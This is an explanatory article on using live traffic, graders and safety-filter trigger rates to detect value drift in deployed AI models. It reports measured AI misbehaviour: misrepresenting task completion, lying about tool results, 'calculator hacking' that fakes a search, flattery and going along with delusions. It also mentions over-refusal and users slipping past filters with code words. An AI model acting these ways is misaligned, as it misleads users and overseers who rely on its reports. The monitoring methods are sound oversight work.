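# Using live traffic to tell whether a deployed AI model's values are drifting

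## What live traffic measures and why its numbers move

Production telemetry is the data a company's software collects automatically while an AI model serves real users. It includes how often a safety filter steps in, which requests the model refuses, how people rate the answers, and what they complain about. Unlike a test, where somebody chooses the questions, telemetry covers whatever people happened to ask that week. This makes it realistic, but nobody holds conditions fixed while it is collected.

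Developers want to use these records to monitor a model's values, meaning roughly tendencies such as being honest and refusing to help with harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, suggests profiling the values a model expresses before and after release to catch unexpected shifts.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and can block them, flag them or send them to another model. The filter flagged 3 of every 1,000 answers last month and 4 this month, a rise of a third. The model still has the same name, and someone at the company asks whether its values have changed.

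### What a deployed system consists of

What users call "the model" consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and the software around them. That software includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), default settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, memory of earlier conversations, tools such as web search, safety filters, and routing, which decides which model gets which request.

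In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to a deployed AI system by layer. Further training and compressing the weights to make them cheaper to run both change the model layer. New system prompts, filters, tools and routing rules change the system layer. The surface layer includes differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface other programs use to access the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules mostly apply to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

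Answering a question uses a model's weights but doesn't change them, so they stay the same even after a hundred million conversations unless somebody replaces them. When people say that a model has drifted, the cause must be one of a few events more ordinary than weights changing by themselves.

The developer may have updated the model without changing its name, which is common. The name "deepseek-chat" has referred to several versions of the model since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers published a central list showing which dated version each such name currently refers to. OpenAI also kept the name GPT-4o for its April 2025 update, which made the model flatter its users and which the company soon withdrew. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (addresses at which programs reach a model) from ten providers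 over more than four months. At one host, Fireworks, the checks detected nine changes across 14 endpoints in a combined 4.1 years of tracking. The method is very sensitive because it looks at the probabilities the model assigns to a single word fragment, so some of these changes may not have been noticeable to users.

The numbers can also move because the software around the model changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT site and through the API endpoints that OpenAI offers for evaluating the same chat models. In 56 long conversations, another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and going along with delusions, through the API, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the site. For GPT-5 the gap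 was smaller, and the site showed more of the bad behaviour. The researchers assumed, from OpenAI's documentation, that the site and the API used the same weights. If so, the differences come entirely from the software. When they tested one endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had reversed, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the weights or the software caused that change.

Memory and long conversations can shift a model's behaviour without any update. In the test conversations in *Model vs. User* (2026), models tended to express a value strongly in the first turn, then more mildly as the conversation went on, moving toward what the user was pushing for. This happened even when nobody had instructed the model to favour a value. If a chatbot's users start having longer conversations, the average strength with which it expresses a value could therefore change even if the system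 stays the same.

Finally, a new situation can expose an old tendency. Kaplan (2026) demonstrated this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by training a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned reasoning down to save money would see the number jump that day and might well blame the setting, although the weights had changed much earlier. The experiment used deliberate training on small models, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

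### Behaviour and values

Telemetry records a model's behaviour, such as its answers and refusals, and observers infer its values from a great deal of that behaviour. Here, "values" means a model's stable tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations, such as honesty or refusing to do harm. The word implies nothing about inner experience, and research on deployed models mostly uses it in the same limited sense. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seems to shape an answer to a question of judgement, and it identifies values from visible patterns in the answers. Kaplan prefers the word "disposition" for much the same thing.

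The values a model expresses depend heavily on who is asking and what they ask for. Huang and colleagues had an AI model label the values in about 308,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice, and "harm prevention" when Claude resisted a user. Claude resisted strongly in 3% of the conversations, typically over requests likely to break Anthropic's usage rules. If such requests became twice as common, "harm prevention" would appear more often in the records even if Claude had not changed.

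Language also affects these numbers. In its July 2026 study, Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and Claude still leaned toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and toward rigor in English and Russian. The average warmth of Claude's answers would therefore rise if it became popular in India.

So it helps to keep three terms apart.

- Drift is any lasting change in how a system under one name behaves toward its users.
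- Value drift is narrower. The model's tendencies have changed, so that it would now act differently in the same situations with the same surrounding software around it. Of the causes above, only new weights can bring this about.
- An alignment regression is a change after which a model acts less as its developer's stated principles require than it did before.

Value drift is not always a regression. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 expressed more caution than Opus 4.6, which leaned toward deference to the user. Whether that difference in values is good depends on the developer's principles. A regression can also happen without value drift, for instance because of a carelessly written system prompt.

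### Five rival explanations

Whenever a number on the dashboard moves, there are five candidates.

1. The users changed. Exams begin, a news story sends people to ask about a drug, the product opens in a new country, or a group of people starts trying to break the rules.
2. The model changed. Somebody replaced the weights.
3. The surrounding software changed. There is a new system prompt, a new tool, a different default setting, or routing now sends some requests to another model.
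4. The measuring tool changed. The filter has a new version or a lower threshold, or a grader (an AI model or a person who labels recorded conversations) is working from new instructions. The sample may also have changed, for example because a privacy rule took some conversations out of it.
5. People's habits of reporting changed. A more visible complaint button brings in more complaints.

The last candidate hardly applies to an automatic filter, but it can be the main explanation for changes in a count of complaints. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote a workshop participant who expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy to respond. They add, citing other research, that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

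The best evidence of how much the numbers move without a new model comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four successive models of the GPT-5 series. For the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Among the largest changes, however, the switch to a new model moved the rate more. OpenAI also altered system prompts while each model was in service, so the movement within a deployment mixes at least the first and third explanations. Still, a moderate rise under an unchanged model looks ordinary.

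One of these causes can also lead to another. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for treating a deployed model as part of a process in which users adapt to earlier answers. If a model gets better at medical questions, users will probably ask it more of them, and harder ones. The developer then sees a change in users that was caused by a change in the model.

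### The rate as a formula

All five explanations fit into one expression. Divide the traffic into segments, slices defined in advance such as a language, a topic or a product. Then:

observed rate = sum over segments of (share of traffic × rate of the behaviour × chance of recording it)

Suppose the chatbot has two segments, health questions and everything else. Health questions make up 20% of traffic, and 2% of the answers to them are bad in the way the filter is meant to catch. For everything else, the figure is 0.25%. The filter catches half of the bad answers in both segments. The flag rate in the first month is then (0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.0025 × 0.5) = 0.003, or 3 flags per thousand answers. Several different changes could raise that rate to 4 per thousand.

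| What happened | Health questions' share of traffic | Bad answers to health questions | Chance of recording a bad answer | Flags per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20% | 2% | 1 in 2 | 3.0 |
| Users ask more health questions | 31% | 2% | 1 in 2 | 4.0 |
| Model or software does worse on health questions | 20% | 3% | 1 in 2 | 4.0 |
| Filter catches more | 20% | 2% | 2 in 3 | 4.0 |

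The last three rows look identical on the dashboard but mean different things for the chatbot's users. When the filter improves, users still get 6 bad answers per thousand. When the mix of questions shifts, they get nearly 8, even though the model treats each kind of question as it did before. Statisticians call this a composition effect, which means the overall rate changes because the segments changed size, while behaviour within each segment stays the same. It isn't evidence of value drift, but users do get more bad answers, and the company may want to address that.

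The formula can't separate a change in the weights from a change in the system prompt, however traffic is divided, because both enter through the middle term. The segments are also coarse. If people start asking harder questions about health, the rate inside the health segment rises and looks like a fault in the model. The chance of recording a bad answer may also depend on how bad it is, because a filter catches blatant cases more easily than subtle ones. If a model's failures became subtler, it could produce fewer flags while doing as much harm as before.

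### Base rates and false alarms

So far the filter has made only one kind of mistake, which is to miss bad answers. Real filters also flag good ones. Three quantities describe the situation:

- the base rate, which is how common bad answers are in the traffic as a whole (6 per thousand in the first month);
- the sensitivity, the share of bad answers that the filter catches (one half);
- the false-positive rate, the share of good answers that it flags by mistake (zero, up to now).

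For a filter, sensitivity is the same thing as the chance of recording in the formula. False alarms need a term of their own:

observed rate = sum over segments of share of traffic × [rate of the behaviour × sensitivity + (1 − rate of the behaviour) × false-positive rate]

Suppose the filter also starts wrongly flagging one good answer in a thousand. Since 994 of every thousand answers are good, this adds almost exactly one flag, and the total goes from 3 to 4. This error rate, which most people would consider excellent, can also produce the rise on the dashboard without any change in users, model or surrounding behaviour.

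False alarms matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. Among other categories, Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their grader found it in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. A filter that caught every real case but misfired on one good answer in a thousand would flag 35 real cases and about 100 false ones per 100,000 answers, so roughly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If the behaviour then doubled, the flags would rise from 135 to 170, an increase of only about a quarter. The total can therefore change much less than the behaviour does, or much more. Williams and colleagues describe their own rates as the output of fixed graders that they had validated but that may be imperfect.

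### The vocabulary of machine-learning monitoring

Engineers were monitoring deployed classifiers long before chatbots, and they have names for the ways data can change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks students' progress, gives a standard version of the definitions, in which X is the input and Y is its correct label.

Covariate shift means the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, when a chatbot launches in Brazil, many more messages arrive in Portuguese, but the same messages still count as harmful.

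Label shift means some labels become more common while the inputs that carry each label look the same as before. For example, if a fraud ring signs up, requests for scam letters might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 but still look much like last year's scam requests. This amounts to a change in the base rate, and writers on medical imaging also call it prevalence shift, according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

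Concept drift means that the correct label for the same input changes. For example, when an innocent slang word becomes a code name for a drug, a message that used to be harmless can become a request to buy narcotics. The medical survey's example is a pattern in chest X-rays that a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Usage varies, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in inputs and labels taken together.

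This vocabulary suits a safety filter well, because a filter is a classifier and, at least in principle, there is a right answer about whether a request is harmful. It suits the chat model much less well, because nobody can supply the correct label for "Should I leave my job?" Even where a right answer exists, good reference data may be lacking, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to monitoring. The lack of labels is a fairly severe limitation because, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains, a detector without labels can detect a change in the inputs, or in the inputs and labels together, but not a change only in the relation between them.

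The type of standard detector a team uses also tends to determine the diagnosis. *What Changed?* (2026) compares two main families. Detectors that monitor the error rate attribute every alarm to a changed relation between input and label, even when only the inputs changed. Detectors that monitor the inputs can report only changed inputs. A team that has only one kind will therefore keep reaching the same conclusion about its model.

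The classical account of drift assumes a fixed model and a changing world, whereas the question about values is whether the model itself has changed. Xie similarly notes that with language models, drift may occur in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the users' feedback or the refusal policy. We can adapt the classical terms by letting Y stand for what the model does instead of what is correct. Value drift then resembles concept drift, because the same request now gets a different response.

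*RADE* (2026) gives a simple statistic: the share of a fixed set of requests on which the old and new versions of the system choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. Because the statistic doesn't use correct labels, it can't distinguish an improvement from a deterioration. The paper treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the requests that produced it. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) warn that more elaborate measures of the distance between two sets of responses have the same limitation. Deciding whether a change is an alignment regression requires judging it against the developer's stated principles. The statistic also counts only types of outcome, so a model that still answered every request but had started to flatter users would score zero.

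## Recording a baseline: choosing behaviours, sampling conversations and grading them

To tell whether an update has made its model start flattering people, a company needs a count of flattery from before the update, called a baseline. It also needs to store the definition of flattery, the sample, the versions in service and the grader with the baseline, so that it can repeat the count the same way later.

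### Turning principles into things to count

Developers state their principles broadly, for example that the model should be honest or should not help with harm. Honesty is too broad to count directly, but people and AI graders can count specific kinds of dishonesty. Of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked at OpenAI, eleven cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty. They report rates per 100,000 assistant turns (single answers from the model) because most of the behaviours are rare.

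| Category | What counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | The model states something as true although its own written reasoning indicates that it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | It says it has done the task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | It misreports what a tool returned, or makes up a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claims of real-world experience | It says it has been somewhere, owns something or knows someone | 49.0 | 34.5 |
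| Self-harm | It gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The wording of a category determines what the company has to log. A grader can't tell a fabricated fact from an ordinary mistake without seeing the model's reasoning, and it can't recognise a lie about a tool's output without seeing that output. So it makes sense to choose the behaviours before setting up the logging.

If a grader has no category for a kind of failure, it records those failures under other categories. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using several batches of generated conversations. The agent's built-in grader could mark an answer down for misreading intent, poor personalisation or the wrong "brand voice", but it had no category for losing track of the order. In 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes describing trouble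 with the cart or with confirming the order, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. Anyone watching those scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone rather than with handling orders.

The list should also cover both excessive compliance and excessive refusal. OpenAI's 20 categories include many kinds of excessive compliance but omit refusing a harmless request, so a model that refused nearly everything would score very well on them. No list is complete, so an "other" category with a free-text note is worth having.

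### Drawing the sample

Williams and colleagues sampled eligible ChatGPT traffic so that every user turn had the same chance of selection. The share of bad answers in such a sample estimates the share in the traffic. Flagged or reported conversations contain far more bad answers per hour of reading, but the rate among them depends on how they were flagged or reported. OpenAI also keeps a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, results on those prompts matched the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, roughly what would be expected by chance.

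Rare behaviours hardly appear in a uniform sample. At GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm, 100,000 turns contain about four cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A company can sample a small segment more heavily if it records the probability of selecting each conversation. For example, if it samples 1 in 100 health conversations and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, each sampled health conversation counts as 100 conversations in the total, and each of the others counts as 1,000.

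Sampling by turn also gives long conversations more weight, so a conversation with 40 turns is 40 times as likely to appear as one with a single turn. Models can behave differently late in a conversation, so it's worth recording each turn's position.

Analysts need to choose segments before they see the numbers. Twenty behaviours in 50 segments make 1,000 rates, and some will jump by chance in any week, so an analyst who picks segments afterwards will always find something that looks like drift. Without any segments, though, a monitor can miss real drift. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling budgets, while one that tracked the topics separately detected it on the same budgets. A short list of segments tied to plausible causes is probably best: language,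 product, broad topic, position in the conversation, and whether the model reasons before answering.

### Consent, exclusions and Clio

A sample of live traffic can leave out some conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex. They also excluded conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them. Before any analysis, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details. The researchers acknowledge that their rates describe the data that remained after these steps.

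The main danger for a baseline is a change in the rules for excluding conversations. If the company starts to include conversations with attachments, the sample will suddenly contain much more document work, and the rate of fabricated facts may well change. The rules therefore need a version number, just like the model.

Privacy also limits who may read the conversations. To let analysts study conversations without reading them, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. An AI model first summarises each conversation. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and the model writes a title and description for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that come from too few people and checks the descriptions again for personal information. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes.

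Grouping conversations is most useful at the beginning, when the company is working out what people use the model for and which segments and behaviours to track. It's less suited to tracking how often a behaviour occurs over months, because each run forms new groups, and a group can grow just because its boundaries moved. Tracking that rate requires a grader to answer the same question about every sampled conversation.

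Somebody has to read conversations to learn how often a grader is wrong, and software doesn't remove that need. A company that allows no human reading of live traffic can measure the errors only on other material, such as WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to their release. The grader may make different mistakes on that material than on live traffic.

### What to store

For every sampled turn, the record should hold:

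- the exact version of the weights, not just the public name;
- the system prompt, default settings, available tools and routing decision;
- the version and threshold of each safety filter, and what the filter did;
- the segment, the sampling odds and the version of the exclusion rules;
- the grader's underlying model, instruction, settings and verdict;
- the conversation itself, with reasoning and tool outputs, for as long as the company may keep it.

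It's better to record version details, such as the system prompt's version, with each conversation than to rely on a release calendar, because a change often reaches some users days before others. Analysts can then also compare conversations under the old and new system prompts.

The record should also include the raw counts. When Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, they entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns. The correct figure was 267.7, and they found the transcription error only during the analysis. GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 would look like more than a fourfold increase over the mistaken figure, but the actual increase was about a fifth.

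### How grader errors distort a rate

Williams and colleagues froze the grader's instruction for each category and ran the same graders before and after release. This removes one source of change in the grades, but a grader consists of both an instruction and a model, so giving the same instruction to a newer model makes a new grader.

A frozen grader still misses some bad answers and flags some good ones, just as a safety filter does. With p as the true rate of a behaviour and no division into segments, the earlier formula for the observed rate becomes:

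flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Suppose 50 in every 100,000 answers contain a lie about a tool. The grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other answers, so it flags 45 real cases and about 100 false ones, or about 145 per 100,000. The company then moves to a newer grader with the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.15%. False flags rise to about 150 and the total to about 195. The dashboard shows an increase of about a third even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

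Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the old grader this is (145 − 100) / 0.899, which gives back 50 per 100,000. But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the company applies the old grader's error rates to the new grader's 195 flags, it gets about 106 per 100,000, so a false rise of a third before correction becomes a false doubling after it.

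### Correcting the rate with human labels

The error rates have to come from conversations that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen formula for AI graders and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both the error rates and the live sample. Leaving out the uncertainty in the error rates makes a corrected rate look much more certain than it is.

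When a behaviour is rare, it is hard to measure the grader's false-positive rate precisely enough. If people label 2,000 good answers, the old grader will wrongly flag about two of them. An estimate from two cases has a standard error of about 70 per 100,000, which is more than the behaviour's true rate of 50. Getting the standard error down to 10 takes about 100,000 labelled good answers. With that many labels from live traffic, the company would get a more precise result by ignoring the grader and counting the bad answers directly. Lee and colleagues found something similar with much more common outcomes. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, none of the seven AI graders they examined was accurate enough to improve on the same number of human labels alone.

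Having people check the flags usually takes less work. In a sample of a million turns, the old grader flags about 1,450, and people who read all of them will confirm about 450. Dividing 450 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct rate of 500 per million. This takes 1,450 readings instead of 100,000, and a change in the false-positive rate no longer affects the estimate because people have removed the false alarms.

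The sensitivity is then difficult to estimate, because the 50 cases the grader missed are scattered among nearly a million unflagged turns, about one in every 20,000. The company can test the grader on bad answers found in other ways, such as through complaints or with a second grader told to flag anything doubtful. But these may be easier to spot than the cases every method missed, which would make the estimated sensitivity too high and the corrected rate too low.

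If the detector flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic pass/fail check reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and ignored the grader's quality scores.

The other common method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the sensitivity at all. People label a random part of the sample, and the company measures by how much the grader's rate exceeds theirs:

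estimated rate = grader's rate on all turns − (grader's rate − human rate, on the labelled turns)

In the example the grader's excess is 95 per 100,000, so the estimate is 145 − 95 = 50 per 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one, and shows that a tuned version does as well as any method can when the labels are yes or no.

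Lee and colleagues object that the method goes wrong when the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the live traffic. This is normal in monitoring, because the company is looking for a change in the rate. Suppose the company labels conversations once and keeps subtracting the same 95. If lies about tools double to 100 per 100,000, the grader flags 190 and the estimate is 95, which is close enough. If the grader caught only half of the cases, the estimate would show only half of any rise. Labelling new conversations every month solves this but costs money.

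The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when a behaviour's rate changes, provided the grader's error rates stay the same, but they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well AI graders told right answers from wrong ones on a set of exam questions. The score was sensitivity plus specificity (the share of negative cases that the grader correctly leaves unflagged) minus one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with a single set of error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

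A company comparing its old model with its new one faces the same problem. If the new model writes more smoothly, its false claims may be harder to catch, so the flagged rate could fall while the true rate rises. Fiedler's graders were weak on those questions, and a better grader would reduce this risk, but it is safer to collect human labels for each model version separately.

A change in users can have a similar effect. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when an unchanged grader gradually stops agreeing with people because the conversations it grades have changed. So a company needs to recheck a grader it validated on last year's traffic, even if the grader is the same.

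### When the graders' criteria move

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people change their minds about what counts as a bad answer while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people grading a model's outputs revised their criteria in response to what they saw, and named this "criteria drift". Teachers do something similar when they adjust a marking scheme after the first pile of essays and then have to mark that pile again. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both domain experts and lay users added criteria after reading outputs, often about formatting and readability. It also raises the question of whether graders are discovering what they care about or only reacting to the examples they saw.

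It's a mistake to freeze an untested grading instruction. A pilot round of a few hundred conversations lets the company revise the criteria while changes are still easy to make. The company then fixes the instruction and regrades all the pilot conversations. It can keep a list of later ideas for the next version.

Criteria drift is a particular problem when checking whether a model has drifted. If answers become slightly more flattering every month, people who read them every month may come to see the flattery as normal and label it that way.

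### Regrading after a change of grader

Sooner or later the grader has to change, because a provider retires the underlying model or the criteria have improved. Many people expect newer graders to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They found three different results:

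- The newer Qwen was more lenient throughout, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- The newer Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.
- The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each.

Only the first result looks fixable with a conversion factor, and even there the factor corrected the average but removed very little of the disagreement about individual proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader on about 200 gradings before using it. If the new grader no longer separates good from bad, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks cases differently, the company should rescore the old cases or keep the old grader. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, a conversion is enough. Zhang and Yang worked with scores for research proposals, so their thresholds may not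 apply to yes-or-no verdicts on chats.

The grader may also change without the company's knowledge if it runs on another firm's API. Li proposes having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors. Because the anchors and their labels never change, any shift in the scores must come from the grader. Li tested this on a real replacement of one Gemini model by another. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on a second. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

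Anchors work for scores that vary from answer to answer, but they are nearly useless for a rare behaviour. Among 200 good answers, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 0.2 on average, and one with a rate of 0.15% flags 0.3. That difference is too small to detect. A large sample of old conversations can reveal it, which is the main reason to keep them.

In the running example, the company runs the new grader on last month's 100,000 turns as well as this month's. If the old grader still works, the company runs it on both months too.

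| Flags per 100,000 turns | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's conversations | 145 | 195 |
| This month's, if behaviour is unchanged | 145 | 195 |
| This month's, if lies about tools have doubled | 190 | 240 |

Figures in the same column differ because behaviour changed, and figures in the same row differ because the grader changed. A dashboard that switches graders between the two months compares the top left figure with one in the right column. It would show a rise from 145 to 195 with no change in behaviour, close to the rise from 145 to 190 that a real doubling produces under the old grader.

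The old and new conversations should go to the grader in one shuffled batch, without dates. This matters a good deal for human graders, because any shift in their criteria during the work then affects both months equally. Grading part of the batch twice with the same version of the grader shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. Zhang and Yang did this and found that rankings changed more between versions than between two runs of one version.

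People should also read the turns on which the two graders disagree (at least 50 per 100,000 here). If the extra flags are false alarms, the old baseline was sound. If they are lies the old grader missed, the old baseline was too low and the company should correct it.

If the old grader is no longer available, the right-hand column is enough to judge the model, but figures published earlier have to be recalculated before the series can continue. After changing its graders, OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's results on its difficult prompts to make those results comparable with later models'.

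Some of the old conversations will be gone by then, because users deleted them or the permitted storage time ran out. The company should regrade the remaining conversations and compare the old grader's rate on them with its original rate on the full set. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, people have deleted some kinds of conversation more than others, and the regraded baseline no longer represents that month's traffic.

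## Reading how often safety filters trigger

A safety filter is a grader that runs on all the traffic instead of a sample. It produces a new count every hour without extra work, so its trigger rate is often the first number on the dashboard to change. But a filter also acts on what it finds, by blocking an answer or sending the request to another model, which limits what the company can learn about the model it filters.

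### Filters on requests and filters on answers

A request filter checks the model's input and can run before the model writes anything. Its trigger rate depends mainly on what people ask and how the company has set the filter. An answer filter checks what the model writes, so its rate depends partly on the model. It also depends on the users, because a model that complies with one in ten harmful requests will give twice as many bad answers when it receives twice as many harmful requests.

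*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with one filter for requests and another for answers. The answer filter scores the text as the model writes it and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single filter that replaced the pair. It reads the request alone, then the answer together with the request. This catches answers that look innocent out of context, for example because the user and the model are using code words.

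A combined filter makes monitoring harder because one count covers both requests and answers. The company therefore needs to log whether the filter triggered before the answer began or partway through it. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic already charges differently for requests it blocks before any output and answers it cuts off midway.

### One model, three trigger rates

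Suppose a request filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 0.1% of requests are harmful. Out of a million requests, the filter flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That is 5,945 flags, a trigger rate of 0.59%, and only about one flag in six is for a harmful request.

If the number of harmful requests doubles, the filter flags 1,900 of them and 4,990 harmless requests, which raises the trigger rate by only about a sixth, to 0.69%.

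If instead the company loosens the threshold until the filter flags 1% of harmless requests, the filter produces 950 + 9,990 flags and the rate is 1.09%. (The looser threshold would also catch some of the 50 harmful requests the filter used to miss, but this hardly affects the total.) This adjustment raises the rate about five times as much as the doubling of misuse did.

The model is the same in all three cases. If the company had replaced it with a much worse one, the request filter would still have triggered on 0.59% of the original traffic.

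### Flagged requests that still receive a flagged answer

The most informative figure is the share of flagged requests that received a flagged answer. The total number of flagged answers rises whenever more people ask for harmful things. Dividing by the number of flagged requests removes much of this effect, so the share better reflects how the model responds when someone asks for help with harm.

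However, false alarms make trigger rates harder to interpret. Suppose the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the answer filter flags exactly those answers.

| What happened | Flagged requests per million | Flagged requests with a flagged answer | Share of all flagged requests | Share of flagged requests that really are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,945 | 95 | 1.6% | 10% |
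| Twice as many harmful requests | 6,890 | 190 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Looser threshold | 10,940 | 95 | 0.9% | 10% |
| Model goes along twice as often | 5,945 | 190 | 3.2% | 20% |

The simple share rises to 2.8% when the users change and to 3.2% when the model gets twice as bad, too close to tell apart in practice. It also falls by almost half when the company loosens the filter. Only the last column isolates changes in the model, and it requires someone to read flagged requests and discard the false alarms. This is manageable because a random sample of 1,000 flagged requests would contain about 160 harmful ones, enough to estimate the denominator to within roughly 15%. The flagged answers are few enough to read in full.

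The figure also requires flagged requests to reach the model, because there are no answers to count if the request filter blocks them. A shadow deployment avoids this problem by having the filter record its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. A shadow deployment is only safe if another filter is protecting users. Without one, the company can give the blocked requests to the model offline and grade answers that no user will see.

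A model can improve without changing how often the request filter triggers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests the model didn't refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. If live attacks resembled the tests, the switch to Astra would have sharply reduced the number of flagged answers but left the number of flagged requests unchanged.

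### Published rates and their units

Developers have published few trigger rates from real traffic, and the ones that exist count different things.

| Filter | What the developer counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| Sharma and colleagues, improved version | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 1.74% |
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical weapons only | Additional refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
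| Cunningham and colleagues, first stage | Traffic sent on for a closer check | about 5.5% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final verdict | Queries refused | 0.05% |

The prototype's rate was 44% because Sharma and colleagues put robustness first. They then lowered it by describing harmless content in more detail, recalibrating the thresholds and widening the training data. The 0.38-point figure represents only 19 conversations, so another sample of 5,000 could easily have given 0.25 or 0.5.

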